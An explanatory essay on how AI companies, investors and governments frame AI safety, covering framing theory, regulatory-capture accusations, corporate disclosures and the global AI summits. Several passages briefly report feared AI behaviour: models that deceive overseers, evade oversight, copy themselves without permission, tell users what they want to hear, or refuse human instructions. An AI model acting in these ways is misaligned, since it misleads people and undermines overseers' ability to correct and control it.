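# How AI developers and policymakers frame safety issues, and how to judge their motives

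## Frames, agendas and motives

People who build, sell or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some dangers, such as biased hiring software and fraud with cloned voices, already cause harm. Others, such as an AI system that nobody can bring back under control, have not happened but would be far worse. No company or government can focus on all of these dangers at once, so each chooses which ones to name, how strongly to stress them and when to raise them. Researchers in politics and communication study these choices as framing and agenda-setting.

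How people frame AI safety can affect who gains money and power. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may welcome a costly safety rule that smaller rivals cannot afford and resist a cheap one on copyright. A minister who describes AI as a race against a foreign power can justify subsidies that would be harder to defend if the discussion were about fraud. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask why a speaker is stressing a particular warning or reassurance now. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, because both self-interested and sincere speakers can be right or wrong.

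### Frames and the weights they move

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that framing involves selection and salience. A communicator selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what should be done. In his example, American journalists covering foreign news during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

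Two speakers can describe the same AI model differently and both have their facts right. Suppose the model can find flaws in software. One speaker calls it a burglar's tool that a careless company is about to release, and asks for testing first. The other calls it a capability that China will soon have, and asks for faster development at home.

What a speaker leaves out can matter as much as what they say. Entman points to the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when American elites argued over whether to go to war soon or rely on sanctions first and probably go to war later. Hardly any prominent figures proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people heard the case for it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

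Framing differs from persuasion, and the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use a simple model to keep them apart. A person's attitude to something is a weighted sum over the considerations that come to mind:

attitude = v(1) × w(1) + v(2) × w(2) + …

Here v(i) is how good or bad the thing looks on consideration i, and w(i) is the weight given to that consideration, with the weights adding up to one. Persuasion changes v(i), while framing changes w(i).

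Suppose a legislator is weighing a bill that would make developers test models before release. She scores it +4 for protection against cyberattack and −3 for its effect on national competitiveness, and gives the two equal weight. Her attitude is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = +0.5, which is mild support. A speech about China then shifts her weights to 0.2 and 0.8, and the sum becomes 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.6. She now opposes the bill, even if the speech made no new claims about it. If someone had instead convinced her that testing takes only a week, and this had changed the −3 to −1, equal weights would have given +1.5. That would be persuasion. A fact-checker could test the claim about how long testing takes, but would have much less to check in the speech about China.

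Because the weights add up to one, stressing one danger takes weight from the others, even when nobody disputes that the others are real. Entman cites a similar survey finding from the AIDS epidemic: a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. He also warns that a frame in a text may not influence its audience. A committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory testing under either wording. Real speeches usually mix the two processes, so the model is better for sorting arguments than for measuring them.

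Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, traced three competing frames in American debate about AI from 2017 to 2019: an innovation frame about growth and productivity, an ethics frame about bias, rights and safety, and a competition frame about losing to China. Of 1,477 tweets on AI from Congress, 417 used the innovation frame, 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame. In about 4.9 million tweets, members of the public used the innovation frame nearly four times as often as the ethics frame. These figures predate the boom in chatbots, and Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has become more prominent since.

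Frames also affect who gets a say. When an issue looks technical and few voters follow it, officials and industry tend to settle it among themselves, which creates an opportunity for regulatory capture (regulation bent to serve the regulated industry). When the same issue is described as a matter of who wins and who loses, more people join the debate. Schiff takes this point from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, writing in 1964.

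### Agendas and sequencing

An agenda is the set of issues that an actor or institution is treating as needing a decision. The political scientist John Kingdon's definition, reproduced in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, includes only the problems to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. The list is short because officials' attention is limited. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the same limit and adds that some problems reach a government's agenda and still produce no policy. Schiff distinguishes the public agenda, which is what citizens talk about, from the institutional agenda, which is what a legislature takes up. An issue can therefore be widely discussed without reaching the agenda of Congress, or can reach it in a frame that the issue's first champions dislike.

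*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, is open about its choice of agenda. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It explains that the evidence is thinnest there and that a United Nations panel is looking at the broader concerns. There is nothing sinister in this, but a minister who treats the report as a full list of AI's dangers will not find copyright in it, whatever the motive for leaving it out.

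Sequencing is the order in which an actor raises issues, including which ones the actor puts off. Climate policy researchers use the word for a deliberate strategy, which *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) treats as a way to make climate measures stricter over time. An actor who wants no measures at all can also use sequencing, by agreeing that a problem is serious and proposing to deal with it later. These two uses can look alike to outsiders for years, partly because there are honest reasons to wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

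### The dangers that compete

Most of the argument is about six dangers. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how unevenly companies treat them. It searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The percentages below are for the top 100, of which 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

- Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, through bias, fraud or surveillance. Discrimination was the risk companies named most, at 41%, and 29% named fraud and scams.
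- Misuse for weapons or cyberattack came second, at 35%. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.
- Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The nearest entry among the 24 is misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Two companies in the hundred named it.
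- Job loss is partly a present harm and partly a forecast, and economists disagree about its eventual size. Only 3% of companies named inequality and unemployment as a risk.
- Concentration of power, in the hands of those who own or control advanced AI, appeared in no company's documents. It has no chapter in the *International AI Safety Report* either, though the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords lists it among the subjects covered. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI strategies, found that governments there gave it little attention, with partial exceptions such as Kenya, whose strategy does raise the power of platforms.
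- Losing a race with China is a danger to a country's wealth and security. It concerns who builds the technology first, whatever the technology then does.

People in the field use "catastrophic risk" to mean the chance of mass harm from AI, usually through misuse or loss of control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humans go extinct or are permanently disempowered.

The race with China appears in the debate as two opposite dangers. In the competition frame, the danger is coming second, so the remedy is to move faster. The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used don't include coming second, but they do include "competitive dynamics", which means developers or states racing at the expense of safety, and the remedy for that is restraint. A panel of 272 specialists placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks for 2025 to 2030, but none of the 100 largest companies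 mentioned it.

Across all 24 risks, the specialists' severity ratings had no detectable relation to the companies' acknowledgements (a rank correlation of −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28). This is not enough to infer bad faith, because companies use AI for different purposes. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with software has more reason to discuss discrimination than misalignment. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable models because they are not publicly listed.

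### Three camps

Outside the companies and ministries, people who disagree about what should come first have formed entrenched camps. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three of these camps, using one manifesto-like text for each.

They chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent the existential-risk camp. The paper puts human survival first. It predicts that an AI more capable than people will pursue its own goals and disempower or kill humanity in the process. It blames competition between laboratories that do not take the danger seriously, and calls for an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development.

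The accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He puts growth first. He sees stagnation as the threat, blames it on regulators and pessimists, and proposes leaving builders and markets alone.

Critical scholars, represented in the comparison by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), give priority to the people AI systems already harm. DAIR argues that technology built under present institutions will reproduce present inequalities. Its researchers want affected communities to help design the work and be paid for it, and they insist on the right not to build a harmful system.

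All three are complete frames in Entman's sense, and a reader who accepts a frame's problem will almost automatically accept its remedy. The camps therefore fight hard over which problem should come first. DAIR's researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction from real harm, and Andreessen regards both safety and ethics campaigners as enemies of progress.

Oldenburg and Papyshev object that each of the three camps treats the future as settled unless its own remedy prevails. They would rather have governments monitor what AI systems do and adjust the rules as harms appear. They address the obvious objection that adjusting the rules would be impossible after a final catastrophe. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators learned from accidents, but they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. Much of the disagreement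 between the camps depends on that question.

Three texts cannot represent three whole movements, and the two scholars don't claim to offer a full taxonomy. Manifestos are also written to rally supporters, so they probably exaggerate the differences between camps. It matters more for judging motives that frontier developers fit none of the three camps well. A company's leaders can fear superhuman AI as MIRI does and still be as eager to build it as Andreessen is.

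### Belief and advantage

Emphasis is sincere when actors stress an issue because they believe it matters that much, and strategic when they stress it for the effect this will have, whatever they believe. An actor can easily do both at once, though people often talk as if it must be one or the other. For example, a campaigner who is deeply worried about human extinction may talk to senators about cyberattacks because that is an issue they act on. She believes everything she says, so her v's in the formula are honest, but she has chosen the w's for their effect.

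Crossing belief with speech gives four cases. The examples concern a developer and the danger that criminals will misuse its models.

| | Issues the warning | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it | Fears misuse, and would also gain from strict licensing that keeps rivals out | Fears misuse, but expects candour to bring lawsuits and lost customers |
| Disbelieves it | Thinks the danger overblown, but wants the licensing | Thinks the danger overblown and sees no reason to raise it |

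An outsider can see whether an actor gains from speaking (the column) but not what it believes (the row). An actor in the top left cell, the mixed case, both believes its warning and gains from giving it, and its words can be identical to those of an actor in the cell below, which gains but doesn't believe. If a disbeliever with something to gain would warn just as readily as a believer, hearing the warning should not change anyone's estimate of whether the speaker believes it. A company that critics show to be profiting from its warnings may still believe them, and profit may play a part today even if defenders show that the founders were worried long before there was any money in it. Words alone are mostly cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice and can't be verified by the listener, so people trying to judge motives tend to look for costly signals, acts that an insincere actor would lose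 too much by imitating.

A company's motives are also hard to infer from its silence about a risk. Saeri and colleagues found that of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. The 11 that did not acknowledge misalignment may think it far-fetched, or may worry about it and say nothing. The researchers point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, to keep a competitive edge, or disclose a risk as a gesture and do nothing about it.

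The table also makes belief look simpler than it is. Entman allowed that communicators frame things unconsciously as well as consciously, guided by the ideas that already organise their beliefs. Someone who has staked a career on a company may come to believe the opinions that suit it, and is then not lying when they express them. Belief also comes in degrees, so an executive may think a danger is real and still exaggerate how serious she believes it to be. A company's founder, lawyers and lobbyists can also belong in different cells of the table at the same time, so a candid private email from one of them is weaker evidence about the company than it seems.

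## Which dangers developers stress, and what they gain by it

AI companies and investors give very different accounts of how dangerous AI is. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both drew attention to AI systems that could design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Daily Sabah reported at the time that each company was releasing a new model every four to six weeks. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have pressed the American government for light regulation, which they present as a way to keep the country ahead. Either message can make money for its senders. Critics usually explain how with a single word, such as "hype" or "capture", but these words cover several mechanisms, some of which work against each other.

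### What a warning can earn

The simplest gain is advertising, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. Investors have the most reason to be impressed, because they have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the technology and need it to be extraordinary.

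Some dangers make better advertising than others, though. Employers can read a prediction that AI will take over half of all office work as a promise of savings, while a developer that warns of biased or invented answers from its chatbot is admitting a defect. If advertising were the main motive, developers would stress the dangers that come from AI's competence and keep quiet about those that come from its incompetence. Far more of the large listed developers that Saeri and colleagues examined acknowledged discrimination than misalignment, which is the reverse of this pattern.

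Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. They stressed themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the ones he describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they pay to reach households. Fear can also put customers off. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, relays a CNBC report that the company would list backlash against AI as a risk in its filing for a share offering. If fear works as advertising, it probably works on investors and business buyers.

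A company may also gain by drawing attention away from one danger and towards another. Suppose a legislature has time for one AI bill this year. A bill on discrimination in hiring software would bind products already on sale, while a bill on loss of control would mostly concern models that nobody has built yet. A developer that expects to lose money on the first bill would rather legislators spent the year on the second. This only works if attention is scarce, and experiments would need to test whether future dangers crowd out present ones in people's minds. The second bill must also cost the developer less, but a duty to pass a safety test before every release could cost a frontier developer far more than a duty to audit hiring software.

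The gain that critics in Washington talk about most is a burden on rivals. Suppose a law makes every developer pay for outside tests, at a fixed $10 million a year:

- for a company with $5 billion in revenue, $10 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.2%
- for a company with $50 million in revenue, $10 million ÷ $50 million = 20%

A Townhall columnist opposes Anthropic's call for mandatory outside audits, arguing that a large company would hardly notice the cost but a small one might have to close.

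If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as some AI laws do in some form, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays its 0.2%, which gives the small company a slight advantage. A threshold based on model size would protect start-ups less well, because a small company that trained a big model would have to pay the full cost.

For a technology giant with $200 billion in revenue, the same $10 million would be 0.005% of revenue. Our $5 billion company would therefore be asking for a rule that costs it forty times as much, relative to revenue, as it costs its richest competitor, which would be strange unless it worried more about start-ups than about giants. Revenue may also be the wrong measure for start-ups, since one that has raised $1 billion from investors can pay $10 million even if it has sold almost nothing.

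Warnings can also improve a company's reputation. Researchers who fear advanced AI may prefer an employer who shares that fear, and a hospital choosing between chatbots may pick the supplier that seems most careful. But people who join because of the warnings are likely to expect the company to act on them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after at most four months there, and wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall reported that his post had 165 million views.

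Finally, the people running a company may believe what they say. Belief explains why they would give warnings that bring in no money and keep repeating them to an unfriendly government. But it leaves open why, out of the several dangers they could raise and remedies they could propose, they chose the ones that suit their company.

### What reassurance can earn

Reassurance attracts less suspicion, perhaps because we expect companies to speak well of their own products. The sums involved are just as large.

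A company that sells advanced AI chips gains if officials think the danger of AI in Chinese hands is remote. If legislators decide the danger is real, they may limit exports, and the company loses a market. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress for such limits.

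How much a chip seller gains by playing down the dangers of exports to China depends on its other customers. Suppose it sells China 200,000 chips a year at $30,000 each, for a total of $6 billion. If chips are scarce and buyers elsewhere would take all of them at $28,000, an export ban would cost the seller $2,000 a chip, or $400 million a year. Its motive to reassure is then much weaker than its sales to China would suggest. A chip seller can also profit from alarm about falling behind China, if the proposed remedy is more data centres at home.

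Developers of open-weight models publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone can download, run and modify it. They cannot monitor what users do with their copies or take the copies back. A law that made developers responsible for misuse would therefore be close to a ban on releasing weights, while it would only be a nuisance to companies that run their models on their own servers. Open-weight developers gain from any argument that misuse is rare or that only the misuser should be held responsible.

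*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes several such arguments from submissions to the US government. Andreessen Horowitz asked the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" and to drop rules based on speculative fear. Meta said that export controls on open weights would weaken the United States and help China. IBM argued that open models are safer because more people look for and fix their flaws.

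The weak point is that giving a model away can benefit its developer only indirectly, for example when other companies build on it and come to depend on the developer's technology. IBM may also be right that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, and its profits aren't evidence either way. Reassuring legislators is also risky, because after a serious attack with an open model they would remember who had told them not to worry.

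Investors in start-ups gain from playing down AI's dangers because the fixed cost of complying with regulation takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If that share is 20%, as in the compliance example, the company's shareholders have a strong reason to call the danger speculative. True Ventures, another investment firm, described compulsory assessments of algorithms as a "gut punch to startups". It may well be right about that, but its submission is no better than Anthropic's as evidence of how large the danger is.

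### The accusation and the replies

Since at least May 2025, David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear strategically. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring article, collects his statements. On a podcast that May, he accepted that loss of control and widespread job loss are legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond the evidence and had an agenda in doing so. By October 2025 he was calling Anthropic's approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has made similar arguments, according to Daily Sabah.

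Sacks became more specific in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July he objected to describing Chinese open-weight models as stolen goods. He said that American companies such as Cursor had built on one of those models, and that Anthropic simply did not want the competition. In August he attacked a plan for a body that would test models before release. He attributed the plan to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and called the body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

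In September Amodei published an essay proposing that the big developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Sacks replied that the developers wanted permission to form a cartel. He also disputed the independence of METR, the testing organisation Amodei had named, because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic would have to wait for approval too, and months of waiting would hurt a company that releases a model every few weeks. Sacks says that approval would slow everyone down so badly that China would win, and also that it would be pure regulatory capture. Both can be true only if the waiting hurts Anthropic's rivals more than it hurts Anthropic. Townhall's columnist gives a possible reason: Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and official approval could keep that gap from closing. But if only the most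 advanced models had to wait, the developers behind them would use the time to catch up.

Sacks also warns about losing control of AI. Freedom Bunker quotes him as fearing a "Frankenstein", an AI that a company has trained to think of itself as a being with moral status, free to refuse human instructions. He gives Claude as his example, and he has picked the version of this danger that counts against the company he opposes.

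AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, made almost the opposite charge in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to talk about dangers that might arise one day. This makes today's discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

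Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events as evidence. In March 2023, Elon Musk and several other executives asked for a pause in work on new language models, but none of them paused. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and its policymakers had until then discussed documented harms. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She then praised voluntary rules and, according to Kayser-Bril, pushed to weaken the Act a few months later.

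This sequence fits his theory, but people may also have started worrying because AI improved sharply in 2022 and 2023. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Sacks thinks the warnings are meant to bring about regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they are meant to prevent it. One company could conceivably want both, if it hoped to swap a costly law about present harms for a convenient one about future harms, but the two charges don't confirm each other. The same is true of two milder charges. Serazio thinks that alarm sells the product by making it look powerful, whereas Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that talk of slowing down was "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash.

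The companies reply that they want the ability to stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared it to being able to take your foot off the gas and put it on the brake. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. That condition alone doesn't show whether the offer was sincere, because a company would insist on it if it feared both the technology and a less careful rival building it first, but also if it wanted credit for the offer and never expected to have to keep it.

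OpenAI's charter gives an older answer to why anyone would build something they call dangerous. It says that an organisation must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. The position is coherent, but it would justify almost any amount of AI development.

Coxon's reply carries more weight than the companies' own because he made it as he was leaving. He wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Serazio answers that the warning can be sincere and still serve as advertising, even if nobody intends it to. That seems logically right to me, but it makes the accusation much weaker, because advertising that nobody intended can't have been the motive for the warning.

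Critics also point out that two of Anthropic's early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, fund groups that campaign on AI safety. Townhall's columnist concludes that the company's owners are paying for the movement that wants it regulated. But people who had long feared AI might well have funded both a campaign and the developer they thought most careful. The connection is a good reason to discount the company's and the campaigners' endorsements of each other, but it doesn't show whether the investors' fear of AI or their interest in profit came first.

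The same columnist makes a better point about remedies. In his essay, Amodei asks for transparency and audits but doesn't mention product liability, which would make developers pay for the damage their products do. An audit costs about the same however much harm occurs, while liability costs more as the harm grows, so one might think a company that sincerely expected catastrophe would mention liability. But the omission doesn't set Anthropic apart. True Ventures, whose interests are nearly the opposite, opposed making developers pay for harm others do with their models, because start-ups could not afford it.

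### What company documents stress

These explanations predict different omissions from what companies publish. A company that wanted to distract legislators from present harms would leave out those harms, and a company that was advertising would leave out its product's defects. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how the wording gives authority to some people and leaves others out.

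Neither prediction fits Google's or Anthropic's documents well, because both companies cover present and future dangers together. Google's documents list bias and misinformation alongside AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. Anthropic's mention terrorists making biological weapons, but also sycophancy, the mundane habit of telling users what they want to hear.

De and colleagues did find that the companies divide responsibility for the dangers among themselves, users, governments and civil society, and say little about who should face consequences once a model has done harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules. Anthropic asked for regulation "as surgical as possible", and warned that burdensome rules would damage the cause of preventing catastrophe. This fits the columnist's complaint about liability, and it applies to both Google, which is known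 for reassurance, and Anthropic, which is known for warnings.

The documents also compare AI to aircraft and nuclear power. De and colleagues think these comparisons make the companies look like experienced stewards of a dangerous technology. That may be true, but governments inspect aircraft and reactors very strictly, so a company that only wanted to avoid oversight would be unwise to mention them.

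The study has no counts, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic writes about weapons twice as often as about bias or ten times as often. Most of its Google quotations come from two documents. It also leaves out anything named individuals wrote outside their company's site, although executives have delivered many of the most famous warnings in essays, interviews and open letters.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked how often certain words appeared each year in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025. The table covers four of those words.

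| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a five-fold rise in the use of "safety" in 2023–2024, but their yearly counts rise from 64 mentions in 2022 to 687 in 2024, nearly eleven times as many. Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word. One of the articles that used such words most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title included "Ethics".

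Raw counts like these can rise simply because a company publishes more. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem, and it shows that OpenAI's emphasis did change. In 2022 its articles used "safe" or "safety" about as often as "alignment" (keeping a system to its designers' goals). By 2024 they used "safe" or "safety" seventeen times as often as "alignment".

It is harder to say what it changed to. "Safety" covers child protection, product testing and the prevention of human extinction, and a word count doesn't distinguish between them. Such counts can be badly misleading. For example, mentions of "policy" peaked at 143 in 2017, when OpenAI had little to say about government. In the branch of machine learning it was then working on, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action.

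A word count estimates the weights in a text, the w's in Chong and Druckman's formula, as the writers chose to present them. Writers with different motives could produce the same counts. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI had far more users to protect and far more regulators to answer. Its staff may also have become more frightened, or its publicists may have found that "safety" was better received than "ethics". To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what the company would have published if talking about safety had brought it no benefit, and no amount of published text can show that.

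Wilfley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language as a substitute for ethical conduct. Their data can't support this because they measured only the language, and they themselves ask future researchers to compare it with the conduct.

Their comparison of audiences is more useful. Words related to ethics appeared in 3.8% of OpenAI's web articles but in 17.2% of the 180 research publications they reviewed. The company seems to describe its work differently to academics and to the public. Part of the difference may come from outside co-authors, who helped write two of the three publications that mentioned ethics most.

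### What companies told the White House

The best comparison of companies comes from their responses to the Trump administration's February 2025 request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan, because they all wrote to the same reader about the same subject. The administration later published 10,068 comments. It had made its own priorities clear. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes a White House official who called the request a first step towards "American AI dominance".

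Carvão and colleagues at Harvard read 45 of the submissions closely and had a language model give every submission up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". They discarded 485 submissions as off-topic or too vague, leaving 9,583. Of these, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals.

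Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" among the companies, with Anthropic as the notable exception. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon took accelerationist positions. OpenAI asked for a federal rule that would override state laws (preemption), arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. Anthropic asked the government to require tests of models that might threaten national security, and to tighten export controls on chips and some model weights. Companies of every kind rarely mentioned discrimination.

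In 2023 the head of OpenAI signed a public warning about extinction. Two years later, the company's submission to the government was mostly about speed, which the government wanted. This is evidence against the view that the industry as a whole sells itself through fear. We would expect such a change if OpenAI was choosing its emphasis strategically, but its managers may also have changed their minds, or thought that a request about state laws was the wrong place to discuss extinction.

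Anthropic also adapted, but less. It kept asking for compulsory tests, which this government was unlikely to welcome, but argued for them on national security grounds, which the government was likely to care about. Anthropic would have written this way if it believed in the danger and wanted to be heard, but also if it wanted a rule that hurt open-weight rivals. Its request for export controls on weights fits the second explanation rather well.

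The labels should be treated with some caution. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85% of the time in the first trial, and the researchers then used Google's because it was cheaper. They instructed it to classify any commenter who stressed American leadership in a global race as a national security hawk, and nearly every company stressed that. They also counted Intel as a safety advocate, largely because it recommended security features built into hardware, which is very different from Anthropic's concerns. The paper has not been peer-reviewed. Its account of the 45 submissions, which includes quotations, is more reliable than its classification of the other nine thousand.

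*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares letters from the same consultation with the finished plan, using software that groups words into topics. Individuals were strongly concerned with AI's effects on people's lives, while companies and other organisations wrote more about developing AI. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

*AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. Many of them got the spending they wanted on training, data centres and energy. The plan left out copyright, which worried nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in, as well as a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI.

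The plan plainly reflects the administration's own views too. The IAPP found that it gave top priority to fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had asked for, and that it went further on export controls than the comments did. Companies had seen the administration's executive order on American leadership before they commented, so the resemblance between the plan and their submissions may mean that they persuaded the government, or only that they had worked out what it wanted to hear.

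## How governments name and rename the problem

A government's new term for a problem can end up in the name and written remit of a public office, where officials use it to decide what to work on, whereas a company's new term may appear only on its website.

Suppose someone sends a ministry good evidence that hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Officials in an AI safety office might investigate, because "safety" is vague enough to cover it, while those in an AI security office could answer that they deal with attackers and weapons. An office's name also affects whom it recruits and who helps it. A security office will look for experts in cyberattacks before experts in employment law, and intelligence services have more reason to share what they know with it.

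In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) reports that some Republicans suspect "AI safety" is a polite name for a left-wing social agenda. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. The suspicion has some basis, since people do use "safety" for work on misinformation and diversity as well as on biological weapons. An American official who wanted to keep testing models for weapons risks therefore had a good reason to drop the word, whether or not she agreed with Cruz.

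### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023. Britain hosted the first, at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of deliberate misuse, loss of control of AI, and "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also mentioned bias and privacy, but their agenda at the end of the declaration covers only the most capable models.

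Six months later, at Seoul, leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. Despite the broader theme, the ministers' statement, published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), contains more specific warnings than Bletchley's. The ministers wrote about models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

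That summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. Its final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025), contains no thresholds. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul in one sentence and devoted most of the rest to unequal access, energy, jobs and market concentration. India's AI Impact Summit followed a year later and was the first of these summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

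| Summit | Dangers in the final texts | Countries missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 ("Safety") | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological threats, disinformation; also bias and privacy | None of the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight | China, Brazil and Ireland, all at Bletchley |
| Paris, February 2025 ("Action") | Digital divides, market concentration, energy use, effects on jobs, false information | United States and United Kingdom, which refused; also four others from Bletchley |
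| New Delhi, February 2026 ("Impact") | Demand for energy and natural resources, unspecified "security aspects" | Nigeria and Türkiye, both at Bletchley |

The Bletchley signatories used the word "risk" 18 times, counting "risk-based", and the Paris signatories used it once. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Indian government, 2026) doesn't use "risk", "harm" or "safety", but uses "voluntary" ten times. Part of the explanation may be that 87 countries endorsed it, since declarations usually lose some content as more countries sign. But that doesn't explain the Paris statement, whose signatories changed the subject as well as softening the language. They raised market concentration, which is close to the one danger that Saeri and colleagues found in no large company's documents.

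The American refusal in Paris seems to reflect an objection to foreign rules more than an objection to concern about any particular danger. The statement it rejected hardly mentions catastrophe. Vice President JD Vance did complain in Paris about "hand-wringing about safety", but according to Kraus, he also attacked European digital law and called for international rules that would help AI development instead of strangling it. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, in which governments promised to respect national sovereignty and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures".

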